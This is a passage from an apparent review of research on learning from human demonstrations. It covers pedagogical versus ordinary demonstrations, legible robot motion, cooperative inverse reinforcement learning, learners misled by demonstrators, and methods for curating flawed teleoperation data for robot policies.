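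The 2018 model also explains loops more naturally. Its teacher plans according to what the observer currently believes, so a player may have reason to cross a boundary again if the observer is still unsure. When Ho and colleagues applied the model to the coloured-tile data, it explained behaviour significantly better than ordinary planning for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group.

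They also tested whether people learn more from these demonstrations. New participants each watched one of the 464 recorded rounds and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the player had been showing, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 78%. Telling participants that the player was trying to teach them raised the odds less, by a factor of 1.14.

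Teaching carried almost no penalty in the coloured-tile game. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) studied a game where it could carry a large one. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next square. Strong jumpers did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. Of the 80 players, 41 had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

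These players jumped more often than the 39 who were just playing, and a larger share of their jumps risted landing on red. A player who tries to jump over a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points in red-tile penalties if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if it is weak, so even a failed attempt suggests that the player expected the jumper to be strong. Ho and colleagues compared this behaviour with that of a simulated teacher designed on the assumption that observers could learn only from where the player landed. That teacher jumped more often than an ordinary player but did not take more risky jumps. The human teachers apparently expected their partners to think about what they were trying to do.

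The teaching model also fitted the ordinary players slightly better than a model of pure performance did, so the two kinds of behaviour were not perfectly distinct. But its advantage was much larger for players who were showing. Another 320 people then watched the games, and their odds of correctly judging the jumpers more than doubled when the player was showing.

### Legible motion

Before these experiments, roboticists had worked on the reverse problem of how a robot should move so that people can tell what it is doing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects given the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the goal. These two properties can conflict.

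Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot has to pick up the one on the right. Reaching straight for it is predictable, but for much of the movement an observer can't tell which bottle the robot is reaching for. If its hand first swings out to the right, the motion is less predictable but the goal is clear sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate what an observer would infer partway through a movement:

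P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the movement so far plus the most efficient way to finish it, minus the cost of the best direct route to that goal. If the extra cost so far is 1 for the right bottle and 3 for the left, and both were equally likely beforehand, the right bottle has a probability of 88%. A legibility score averages the true goal's probability over the movement, giving more weight to the early part. The robot starts from the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise this score. It learned to exaggerate its movements, as animators do, although nobody programmed it to.

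Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded fast, correct answers, and the predictable paths averaged 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

Other viewers rated how well each path matched their expectations. The direct path was rated highest for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. In a follow-up, five people each expected HERB to move in a different way. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. An observer can recognise an exaggerated movement only if they know what an ordinary one looks like. The same is presumably true of a machine that learns from people, which may misinterpret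 a teacher if it misjudges what people find easy.

Useful exaggeration also has a limit. In a case with two goals, the legibility score kept rising as the path became more extreme. But *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in experiments that viewers became less confident about the robot's goal once exaggeration passed a certain point. Some apparently began to suspect that it was pursuing neither goal. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient the path could be.

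A similar idea applies to speech. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a robot that explains its plan by making the most informative statements first, instead of listing its actions in order. The paper reports that this strategy was effective with participants in 12 simulated warehouse scenarios.

### How general the effect is

People who intend to teach don't always change what they do. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), teachers played a game in which objects had different values, and taught a learner by either demonstrating or sending messages. Most of those who demonstrated played for the highest score, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. When demonstrators played suboptimally, they showed no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to show its value. Demonstrations were also less likely than language to convey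 nuanced information, although they were more robust when teacher and learner saw different things.

The task may explain part of the difference from the grid experiments. Ho and colleagues point out that if a learner will face the same task, the best way to teach it is to do it well and let the learner copy every move. Showing should differ from doing only when the learner has to apply the lesson elsewhere. The players in the coloured-tile game knew that their partners would use a different grid, and they had practised with every reward function the partner might need to distinguish.

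These small online tasks are good for testing whether an instruction to teach changes behaviour, because the researchers know the true reward and give both groups the same rounds. Researchers can also check whether observers learn the right thing. But we can infer little from them about how much people would change a demonstration of cooking or driving, where there is far more to teach and the demonstrator may not know what confuses the learner. The coloured-tile results also come from one set of 58 players, whose games the later papers reanalysed, so the new models' success is not an independent replication. The jumper experiment provides more independent support because it used new players and a different task.

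### Why inefficient demonstrations can be good data

A teaching demonstration can be a poor performance and still be more useful to the learner than an efficient one. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated drivers that planned only a short way ahead, whose mistakes revealed preferences that perfect driving would have hidden. Unlike those drivers, which were informative by accident, teachers take detours deliberately to inform the learner.

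Methods that estimate skill can easily miss teaching intent. Suppose players lose a point for every step, and several of them loop over orange tiles to show that the tiles are safe. A learner that fits a rationality parameter β to each player may treat the loops as noise and give less weight to everything that player does. A method that infers rewards from rankings, such as T-REX, could make a worse mistake if the rounds are ranked by score. Rounds with loops would score lower than direct ones, so the method could conclude that orange tiles are harmful. A policy trained on these rounds by behavioural cloning would learn to walk in circles.

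Researchers who collect demonstrations could reduce these risks by recording whether they asked people to perform the task or to teach it. Researchers who know the true reward can judge a demonstration by how well a learner recovers that reward from it, as Ho and colleagues did, in addition to how many points the demonstrator earned.

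## Whether a learner should assume it is being taught

Players who looped over orange tiles to show that the tiles were safe helped even a learner that assumed they were just playing. A learner that treated the loops as teaching might learn more from them, but it could misinterpret anyone who wasn't teaching.

### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning from a person as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what each of them does and on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns more by watching the person act. In the version closest to ordinary demonstration, the person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

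Because the person and the robot share a reward, she benefits when the robot understands θ better. This gives her a reason to teach, although the game doesn't reward teaching directly. The robot has the same reason to learn. If it sees her making coffee, it learns to bring her coffee rather than to want some itself, because it doesn't adopt her desires as its own.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and the person ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumed she was maximizing the value of her own items would conclude only that θ was below 0.5. It would use the average of the remaining values, 0.25, as its estimate and make 90 staples, worth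 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

When both players allow for this, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that efficient behaviour is not always the best response to a robot that expects it. A designer who assumes that people will simply perform the task may therefore give them a reason to act differently.

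The paper also reports grid simulations in which a robot watched a demonstration and then had to act from a random starting point. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 reward functions, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations, even though it used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which makes no allowance for teaching. It learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable, because random behaviour and perfect behaviour can each look the same under many reward functions. The demonstrator was an algorithm designed around the robot's learning method, which few people would know so well.

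### Interpreting a demonstration as a lesson

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, add a robot that expects to be taught. They call it pragmatic, a term from the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means, partly by considering why she chose those words. The person in their model follows the Boltzmann formula, but the value of each action now includes its effect on what the robot believes. The robot uses the same formula to interpret her actions. Because her choice of action and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, the method looks for behaviour and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

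In one simulation, a person wants to make soup, but the robot believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it infers soup.

With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

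| How reliable the person is | Literal robot, person who ignores its beliefs | Pragmatic robot, person who considers its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but each robot worked with a simulated person who behaved exactly as it expected. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and reports the same teaching and pragmatic interpretation in larger ones.

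Even when both are trying to communicate, a person and a robot can misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue button and a red button who wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is to press the blue button for the blue object, but pressing it for the red one works just as well if the robot expects that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise assume that the two players in their game can coordinate perfectly beforehand on the best pair of strategies, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

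### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan studied what happens when the learner is wrong about whether a person is teaching. In their main example, a person can reach her destination by walking on grass or on pavement. Pavement is always allowed, and the learner initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. A literal person walks on the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. A literal learner that sees her on the pavement therefore gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + ½), or 2/3.

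A teacher chooses each path in proportion to the probability that the literal learner would give the truth after seeing that choice. If walking on the grass is allowed, that probability is 1 for the grass and 1/3 for the pavement, so she walks on the grass three times out of four. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. A pragmatic learner expects this, so when it sees somebody on the pavement, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + ¼), or 4/5.

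That is the right conclusion if the person is teaching but too strong if she is literal, since she might easily have taken the pavement for no reason. A literal learner watching a teacher makes the opposite mistake and draws too weak a conclusion. Averaged over allowed and forbidden grass, the four pairings have these log losses (lower is better):

| Person | Learner | Log loss | Typical probability given to the truth |
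|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0.313 | 73% |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.340 | 71% |
| Literal | Literal | 0.477 | 62% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.514 | 60% |

### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the learner share a payoff. If U is that payoff, then

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

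where the person comes first in each pair. The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic learner is the best response to a teacher, so a literal learner can't do better with her.
2. A teacher changes her behaviour to suit the literal learner, so the two of them do at least as well as that learner would with a literal person.
3. The literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so a pragmatic learner can't do better with her.

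The proof assumes that the learner responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects. The person can be irrational to any degree, as long as trying to teach the literal learner doesn't make the outcome worse.

It follows that treating a teacher as literal gives a result at least as good as treating a literal person as a teacher. But that comparison involves two different people, and designers usually choose the learner without knowing who will demonstrate. Their choice depends on whether a pragmatic learner gains more with teachers than it loses with literal people, which the theorem does not establish. In the grass example, it gains 0.027 with a teacher and loses 0.037 with a literal person, so it is the better choice on average if more than about 57% of people teach. For a cautious designer, the theorem supports the literal learner, because its worst result is never worse than the pragmatic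 learner's worst.

### A test with people

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, in which some players knew that a partner would learn from their moves. The learners had to pick the right reward function out of eight. They used Ho and colleagues' models of ordinary players and teachers, with the settings that best matched these recordings.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with ordinary players than the literal learner did with people who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly, but not significantly, better than the pragmatic one with the people who were trying to teach, so assuming that they were teaching brought no visible benefit. The pragmatic learner did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so real teachers must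 have behaved differently from the model.

Perhaps some of the would-be teachers weren't teaching. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the ordinary players. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just played, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

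They also tried a model in which each player switches between teaching and playing from one move to the next. An even mixture was the best single setting for the whole group, and the pragmatic learner was 97% accurate with simulated players who followed it. When each simulated player instead had the mixture that best fitted one real person, accuracy again fell to 90%. Even adding 1% of one model to 99% of the other fitted people far better than either model alone. This may be because a single move to which a pure model gives almost no probability can hurt its fit more than many well-predicted moves help it.

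Neither mixture explains the whole result. At 90%, the pragmatic learner was still more accurate than the literal one in these simulations, but not with real people. Those people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. Their strongest argument for the literal learner is that it performed better under these unknown departures. Giving the pragmatic learner the mixture model didn't help, although that model predicted people's moves better.

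This is good evidence against relying on one particular model of teaching, even one fitted to the people in question. It is weaker evidence against pragmatic learners in general, because it comes from one small game and a more accurate model of how people teach might give a different result.

### When both sides are artificial

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) reports much better results for pragmatic learners, using two simulated robots with arms that stack blocks. Suppose a green block is next to a red one, a blue block is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block over, the learner could think the goal is to have blue next to red. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

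The researchers trained a pedagogical teacher by giving it an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements. In 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. They gave some of the learners the same extra reward and called them pragmatic. The score below multiplies the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner identified by its success rate at reaching goals:

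| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the two middle rows are in the opposite order to Milli and Dragan's ranking. This is consistent with their theorem, because "pragmatic" has a different meaning here. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learner practises acting in ways that make its own goals recognisable, and uses its own policy to interpret what the teacher does. Neither robot has a model of the other, so the learner doesn't assume it is being taught and has no belief about the teacher's intentions that could be false. This is probably why the extra training helped even with an ordinary teacher.

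The task was also easier because the teacher told the learner whether each guess about the goal was correct, and the learner trained only on demonstrations it had understood. The two robots also had the same kind of body and learned in similar ways, so the learner could guess the teacher's goal by working out which goal would have led it to make the same movements. A human teacher could confirm a robot's guesses, but would not move like the robot.

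### When the demonstrator wants the learner to be wrong

The second line of Milli and Dragan's proof works only if the person and the learner want the same thing. Otherwise, a person who changes her behaviour to get a better result for herself may leave the learner worse off than if she had behaved literally.

A gardener who wants to keep robots off her grass, even though they are allowed on it, might always walk on the pavement. A literal learner would then give a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden, and a pragmatic one would give 4/5, so expecting a lesson makes the learner easier to mislead. A learner that knew her motive would leave the probability at 1/2, because she would have taken the pavement whether or not the grass was forbidden.

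People can also have a reason to mislead a robot that is trying to serve them all. Suppose a heating system averages the temperatures that two housemates choose. One chooses 18°C. The other wants 22°C, so she chooses 26°C. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, used essentially this calculation to manipulate maximum-entropy IRL on a small grid, where a robot learned one reward function from two people's routes. The second person's best route was honest when the first valued something that the second also liked, but the second did better by exaggerating when the first valued only something that the second didn't care about.

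Fickinger and colleagues also apply a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does afterwards, almost any rule for combining demonstrations will sometimes reward dishonesty. Among rules that don't involve chance, the only exceptions are those that let one person decide everything or allow only two outcomes.

People have more reason to demonstrate honestly when they receive the outcomes of their own demonstrations. For example, a person values three options at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and receives the value of whichever she picks in each demonstration. The robot then makes one choice. If she demonstrates more than 25 times, any plan in which she picks her favourite less than 90% of the time is worse for her than always picking it. She would lose at least 0.2 on each of more than 2.5 turns, which is over 0.5 in total,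 and the robot's one choice can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. This protection against misleading demonstrations disappears if the robot makes thousands of choices. Always picking her favourite also reveals only which option she likes most, not how strongly she prefers it, so the robot may still choose badly for the group.

### Learners that expect deception

A learner can sometimes make lying unprofitable if it knows what the demonstrator might be hiding. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas while a poacher attacks one of them. If the poacher attacks the patrolled area, he is caught and loses 1. If he attacks the unpatrolled area, his gain depends on prices. When they are uneven, he gains 3 in area 1 or 1/3 in area 2, and when they are even, he gains 1 in either area. The ranger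 doesn't know the prices and tries to infer them from the poacher's behaviour.

If prices are uneven, the ranger's best plan is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of 0. But if the poacher behaves as though prices were even, the ranger will divide her time equally. He can then attack area 1 and make an average of 1, while her average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

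To prevent this, the ranger can cover area 1 very slightly more than area 2 in her even-price plan. A poacher facing even prices would then attack area 2, so an impostor would have to attack it too, and he would lose by doing so. The ranger loses only 0.005 from this change when prices really are even. However, she needs to know all the possible sets of prices beforehand, and Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best plan is computationally hard in general.

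The demonstrator's side of the problem can be easier. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that someone in the poacher's position can always compute which preferences to fake for the best or nearly the best result, even without a fixed list to choose from. A learner that ignores other people's motives and learns only from its own rewards can also be manipulated. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that an opponent who knows those rewards can steer the learner towards an outcome the opponent prefers. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a way for people who only want privacy to hide their strategy from an IRL algorithm by deliberately making worse choices.

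Deception and suspicion can build on each other. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate a shopper who walks to one of two fruit stalls while a seller watches. The seller infers which fruit she prefers and sets the prices for her next purchase. A shopper who anticipates this makes choices that reveal less about her tastes, and a seller who expects that gives those choices less weight. But too much suspicion is harmful. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulations in which overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that an honest partner was tricking them, and lost out as a result.

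These results come from theory and simulation, but people do change their behaviour when they know how an algorithm learns from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

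Most of these people probably wanted better recommendations, so they were closer to teachers than to poachers. A learner that took an ignored song as a sign of dislike would still be wrong about the song, whether it assumed the listener was reacting naturally or teaching. But it would recommend fewer similar songs, which is what the listener wanted.

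## Robot policies trained on imperfect human demonstrations

Most people who record demonstrations for robots know that a machine will learn from them, but they may still demonstrate badly because controlling a robot from a distance is hard. In teleoperation, a person (the operator) moves a robot with hand controllers, a VR headset or a similar device while watching it directly or on a screen. The system records camera images, the robot's joint positions and the operator's commands many times a second, and developers use these records to train a policy, often by behavioural cloning. A successful demonstration may still include hesitations, dropped objects, second attempts and roundabout movements, and the policy learns to copy those too.

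### Errors caused by the equipment

Some of these flaws would appear no matter how skilled the operator was. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) drew on 207,030 hours of records to study how equipment affects demonstrations, although its experiments were much smaller.

Delay is one cause of imperfect demonstrations. If the robot's hand moves at half a metre a second and the video arrives 200 milliseconds late, the hand is 10 cm ahead of where it appears to be. The operator overshoots, waits for the picture to catch up and moves back. In a simulated test with a 2 cm target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average time to reach it, from about 13 seconds to 26.

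Awkward controls also slow people down. They took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot when they had to move every part of the robot's body with hand controllers. The median was 16.7 seconds when the headset steered the base and head and software positioned the waist.

The robot may also be unable to move as a person would. At best, a humanoid robot's arm could reach 55% of the positions the team tested in a vertical slice through its shoulder, and across the slice it could achieve an average of only 41% of the tool directions. An operator may take a detour because the direct path is impossible, and a learner that assumed the direct path was available would infer that she preferred the detour. Freedman and colleagues' robot made the same mistake when it assumed that the shopper had noticed the peanuts.

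Operators can base good decisions on information that the robot's cameras don't record. The Maniformer team put a block outside the robot's view and had operators pick it up with the nearer hand. When the operators already knew where the block was, the trained policies chose the correct hand in about half of the trials, no better than guessing. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy learned to do the same and chose correctly in all 30 trials. Leaning over makes the demonstration longer, so someone cleaning the data might well remove it as wasted movement.

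### How a cloned policy copies these flaws

Behavioural cloning has trouble when demonstrations show different actions in similar situations. If half the operators move the robot's hand to the left of a cup and half to the right, a policy that learns the average movement will drive the hand straight into the cup.

Pauses create a similar conflict. At 30 frames a second, an operator who hesitates for three seconds produces 90 frames in which she does nothing and one almost identical frame in which she moves. A policy that uses only the current image and copies the most common action will never move. If it instead samples each action as often as she took it, it will pause for about three seconds on average.

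Long tasks also suffer more from covariate shift, the build-up of small errors in a cloned policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists these compounding errors among the problems that undermine deployed robots. If a policy has a 1% chance each second of drifting into a state it cannot recover from, it will complete a 10-second task 90% of the time but a two-minute task only 30% of the time. Second attempts are therefore useful in training data because they show how to recover from dropping an object, although the policy can also learn to drop it from the same demonstrations.

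To measure how much policies copy flaws in demonstrations, the Maniformer team trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations. The share of demonstrations with pauses and detours ranged from 0 to 80%. At 80%, the average demonstration path was 21.5 cm longer than in the clean data, and the policy's path was 19.4 cm longer, about 90% of the extra distance. The policy reproduced only 45% of the extra jerkiness. It took 32.6 seconds to complete the task, up from 25.3 seconds with clean data.

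Errors that cancel out across a dataset can still harm a policy. In another test, the team shifted the recorded joint angles by a fixed amount in each batch of demonstrations to mimic slightly miscalibrated sensors. The robot had to hand a test tube from one arm to the other and put it in a rack. With clean data, the policy succeeded in 63% of trials. When every batch was shifted, it succeeded in only 20%. The shifts averaged zero across the dataset, but each recording was consistently off, so the policy was never trained on a correct one. A policy trained on 25 clean demonstrations and 75 shifted ones did as well as the one trained on clean data, succeeding in 67% of trials.

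These tests covered a few tasks and one kind of policy, and some relied on a single training run, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Operators of different skill

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks, using datasets of varying quality. They released the data as a benchmark called robomimic, which made it much easier to study differences between operators. Some of the datasets came from proficient operators, as *RoboTron-Mani* (2024) describes. Others came from six people whose skill was labelled "better", "okay" or "worse". Each of these mixed datasets has 300 demonstrations of one task, such as putting a can in a bin or fitting a square nut over a peg.

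*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) credits the robomimic study with showing that removing the worst demonstrations from a mixed dataset can significantly improve a policy. Robomimic had skill labels to identify those demonstrations. Most datasets don't, so researchers have developed automatic ways to choose which demonstrations to remove, which they call curation.

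### Scoring demonstrations by their motion

Sojib and colleagues score a demonstration using only the path of the robot's hand. A Fourier transform splits the path into slow and fast oscillations, and the score is their total power. They expect shaky movements with many corrections to score high, so they remove the highest-scoring demonstrations. Scoring a dataset takes about 10 seconds, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods.

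They removed half of each dataset and trained policies on the rest. On robomimic's can task, success rose from 91% to 100%. The gains were much larger with demonstrations from 15 lay users, where success rose from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on the nut task. Choosing demonstrations by human skill labels gave only 71% and 73%, so the labels were not the best guide to which demonstrations to keep. These policies received exact positions as input. When policies received camera images instead, the gains were generally smaller, and success on robomimic's nut task fell slightly, from 87% to 85%.

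However, the published formula does not really measure shakiness. It adds up the power at every frequency, and by Parseval's theorem that total depends on which positions the hand occupied and how many the system recorded, but not on their order. Shuffling a smooth movement into wild jumps would leave the score unchanged. The score mostly rises with the length of the recording and the hand's distance from the coordinate origin. It may work because clumsy demonstrations take longer, but Sojib and colleagues compared it with path length and jerk, not with duration.

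They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to adapt an existing policy. Removing 40% of the demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%, and the policy improved for all five people. The researchers tested each policy only 20 times, so the individual results are rough, but the demonstrations are the sort a robot might get from its owner.

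### Scoring demonstrations by their influence

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) define a good demonstration as one that helps a policy imitate a few other demonstrations that researchers have chosen as examples of success. Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were given more weight.

The researchers first train a policy on all the data. For each recorded situation s and action a, they then compute g(s, a), the direction in which learning from that moment would push the policy's parameters, scaled to length 1. They compare this direction with those from the chosen demonstrations and keep the best match:

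score(s, a) = max over (s′, a′) of g(s, a) · g(s′, a′)

The dot product is 1 if the two moments change the policy in the same direction and −1 if they change it in opposite directions. Taking the best match works better than averaging, because a moment of reaching for a banana is barely relevant to a moment of putting it down. A demonstration's score is the average over its moments.

Lee and colleagues tested this method on a robomimic dataset with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, using 10 other successes as examples. Of the data the method kept, 99.4% came from successful demonstrations, and the resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. With a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In both tests, the researchers set the number of demonstrations to keep to the true number of successes, which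 they would not normally know.

In a further test, all the demonstrations showed a robot successfully moving a peach, a mango, a snack or some gum, and the method picked the half that would best help the robot move a banana. The policy succeeded 93.3% of the time. The method's score therefore measures relevance to the chosen examples as much as skill. If those examples all shared a bad habit, the method would presumably give higher scores to other demonstrations with that habit.

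### Scoring each moment by its progress

Rejecting a whole demonstration also throws away its good parts. In *WARP-RM*, Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) score individual moments by how quickly they advance the task. They play successful demonstrations at varying speeds, sometimes backwards, and train a model to predict from the images how far the recording has moved forwards or backwards in time. When a demonstration is played at normal speed, the score is about 1 if the task advances at a typical pace, about 0 if it stalls, and negative if the robot undoes its work, for example by dropping a shirt. The policy learns only from one-second pieces that end with a score above 1, and the fastest pieces count most.

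The researchers tested this on folding crumpled T-shirts. All the training demonstrations had ended in success, but some had taken much longer than others:

| Longest demonstration included | Number of demonstrations | Shirts folded after plain cloning | Shirts folded after progress scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2,427 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 90 seconds | 4,124 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
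| 120 seconds | 6,473 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Plain cloning got worse with more data, even though the larger datasets contained everything in the smaller ones. Policies trained on the larger datasets often kept making tiny adjustments until the four-minute limit. Leaving out only the moments that moved the task backwards hardly helped. On the middle dataset, the resulting policy folded 3 shirts out of 20.

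In 512 simulated scenes, a robot put 290 bottles an hour into a bin when trained on data selected by progress scoring, compared with 237 after plain cloning. Training on the same amount of randomly chosen data gave 230 bottles an hour, so the improvement came from the choice of data rather than its smaller size. Yu and colleagues also compared the scores with 24 mistakes that independent annotators had marked in shirt-folding demonstrations. The score was lower during 23 of these mistakes than during productive moments. They acknowledge that this does not show whether the method keeps useful recoveries.

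### Unusual data and harmful data

A score for curating demonstrations might flag unusual ones without flagging those that damage a policy. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tests for this using recordings of a scripted controller that picks up an object and carries it to a goal in a simple simulator. Bedi spoiled 40% of the recordings. One test used subtle defects such as shaky actions, tremor and recordings cut off halfway. In the other, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way.

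Seven scores then ranked the recordings. Five used only the robot's actions, while the nearest-neighbour and typical-path scores also used the situations the robot passed through. Detection in the table below is the chance that a clean recording gets a better score than a defective one, so 50% is guessing. The last column shows how often a policy succeeded after training on the recordings each score preferred:

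| Score | Detection of subtle defects | Detection of early release | Policy success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 87% | 86% | 48% |
| Typical path | 53% | 76% | 37% |
| Outlier detector | 97% | 54% | 35% |
| Length | 63% | 50% | 39% |
| Variability | 0% | 47% | 31% |
| Combined score | 0% | 29% | 32% |
| Smoothness | 48% | 24% | 27% |
| No selection | – | – | 36% |
| Clean recordings only | – | – | 63% |

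The variability score ranked the subtle defects exactly backwards, because noise and tremor make actions more varied and the score is based on the assumption that variety is a sign of useful exploration. The smoothness score tended to be higher for recordings in which the robot dropped the object. Only the nearest-neighbour score clearly improved the policy, by 12 of the possible 27 percentage points. (Bedi describes this as a third of the gap, but it is closer to 45%.) The typical-path score detected early release fairly well but hardly improved the policy, perhaps because it also rejected good recordings that the policy needed.

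Bedi's explanation uses the distinction between noise and systematic bias. Shaky actions look odd, but they vary around the right movement, so cloning partly averages them out. Opening the gripper too early can look smooth and ordinary, but the same wrong action occurs at the same stage of the task, so more recordings reinforce it. Subtle defects lowered the policy's success from 72% to 55%, while early release lowered it from 63% to 36%. An unusual recording can be especially useful if it shows a recovery that no other recording contains.

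Bedi chose one family of defects that shows in the actions and another that shows only in the situations, so the failure of the action-only scores is partly a result of that choice. The simulator had a single task, and each result is an average of three training runs. The 70% success from selecting by smoothness in the subtle test may well be luck, since the score detected those defects no better than guessing. The audit did not include influence functions or WARP-RM. It is good evidence that researchers should judge a score by the policy it produces, but it does not show how often these failures happen with human operators.

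### Helping operators record better data

Researchers can also try to prevent bad demonstrations. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews each recording as soon as it ends. One AI model estimates from the images which step of the task the robot has reached, and other software looks for jerky movements, stalls and joints close to their limits. A language model then turns the results into advice, such as to grasp an object at its very edge to leave room for the other hand. When checked against expert review of 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged 2 successes.

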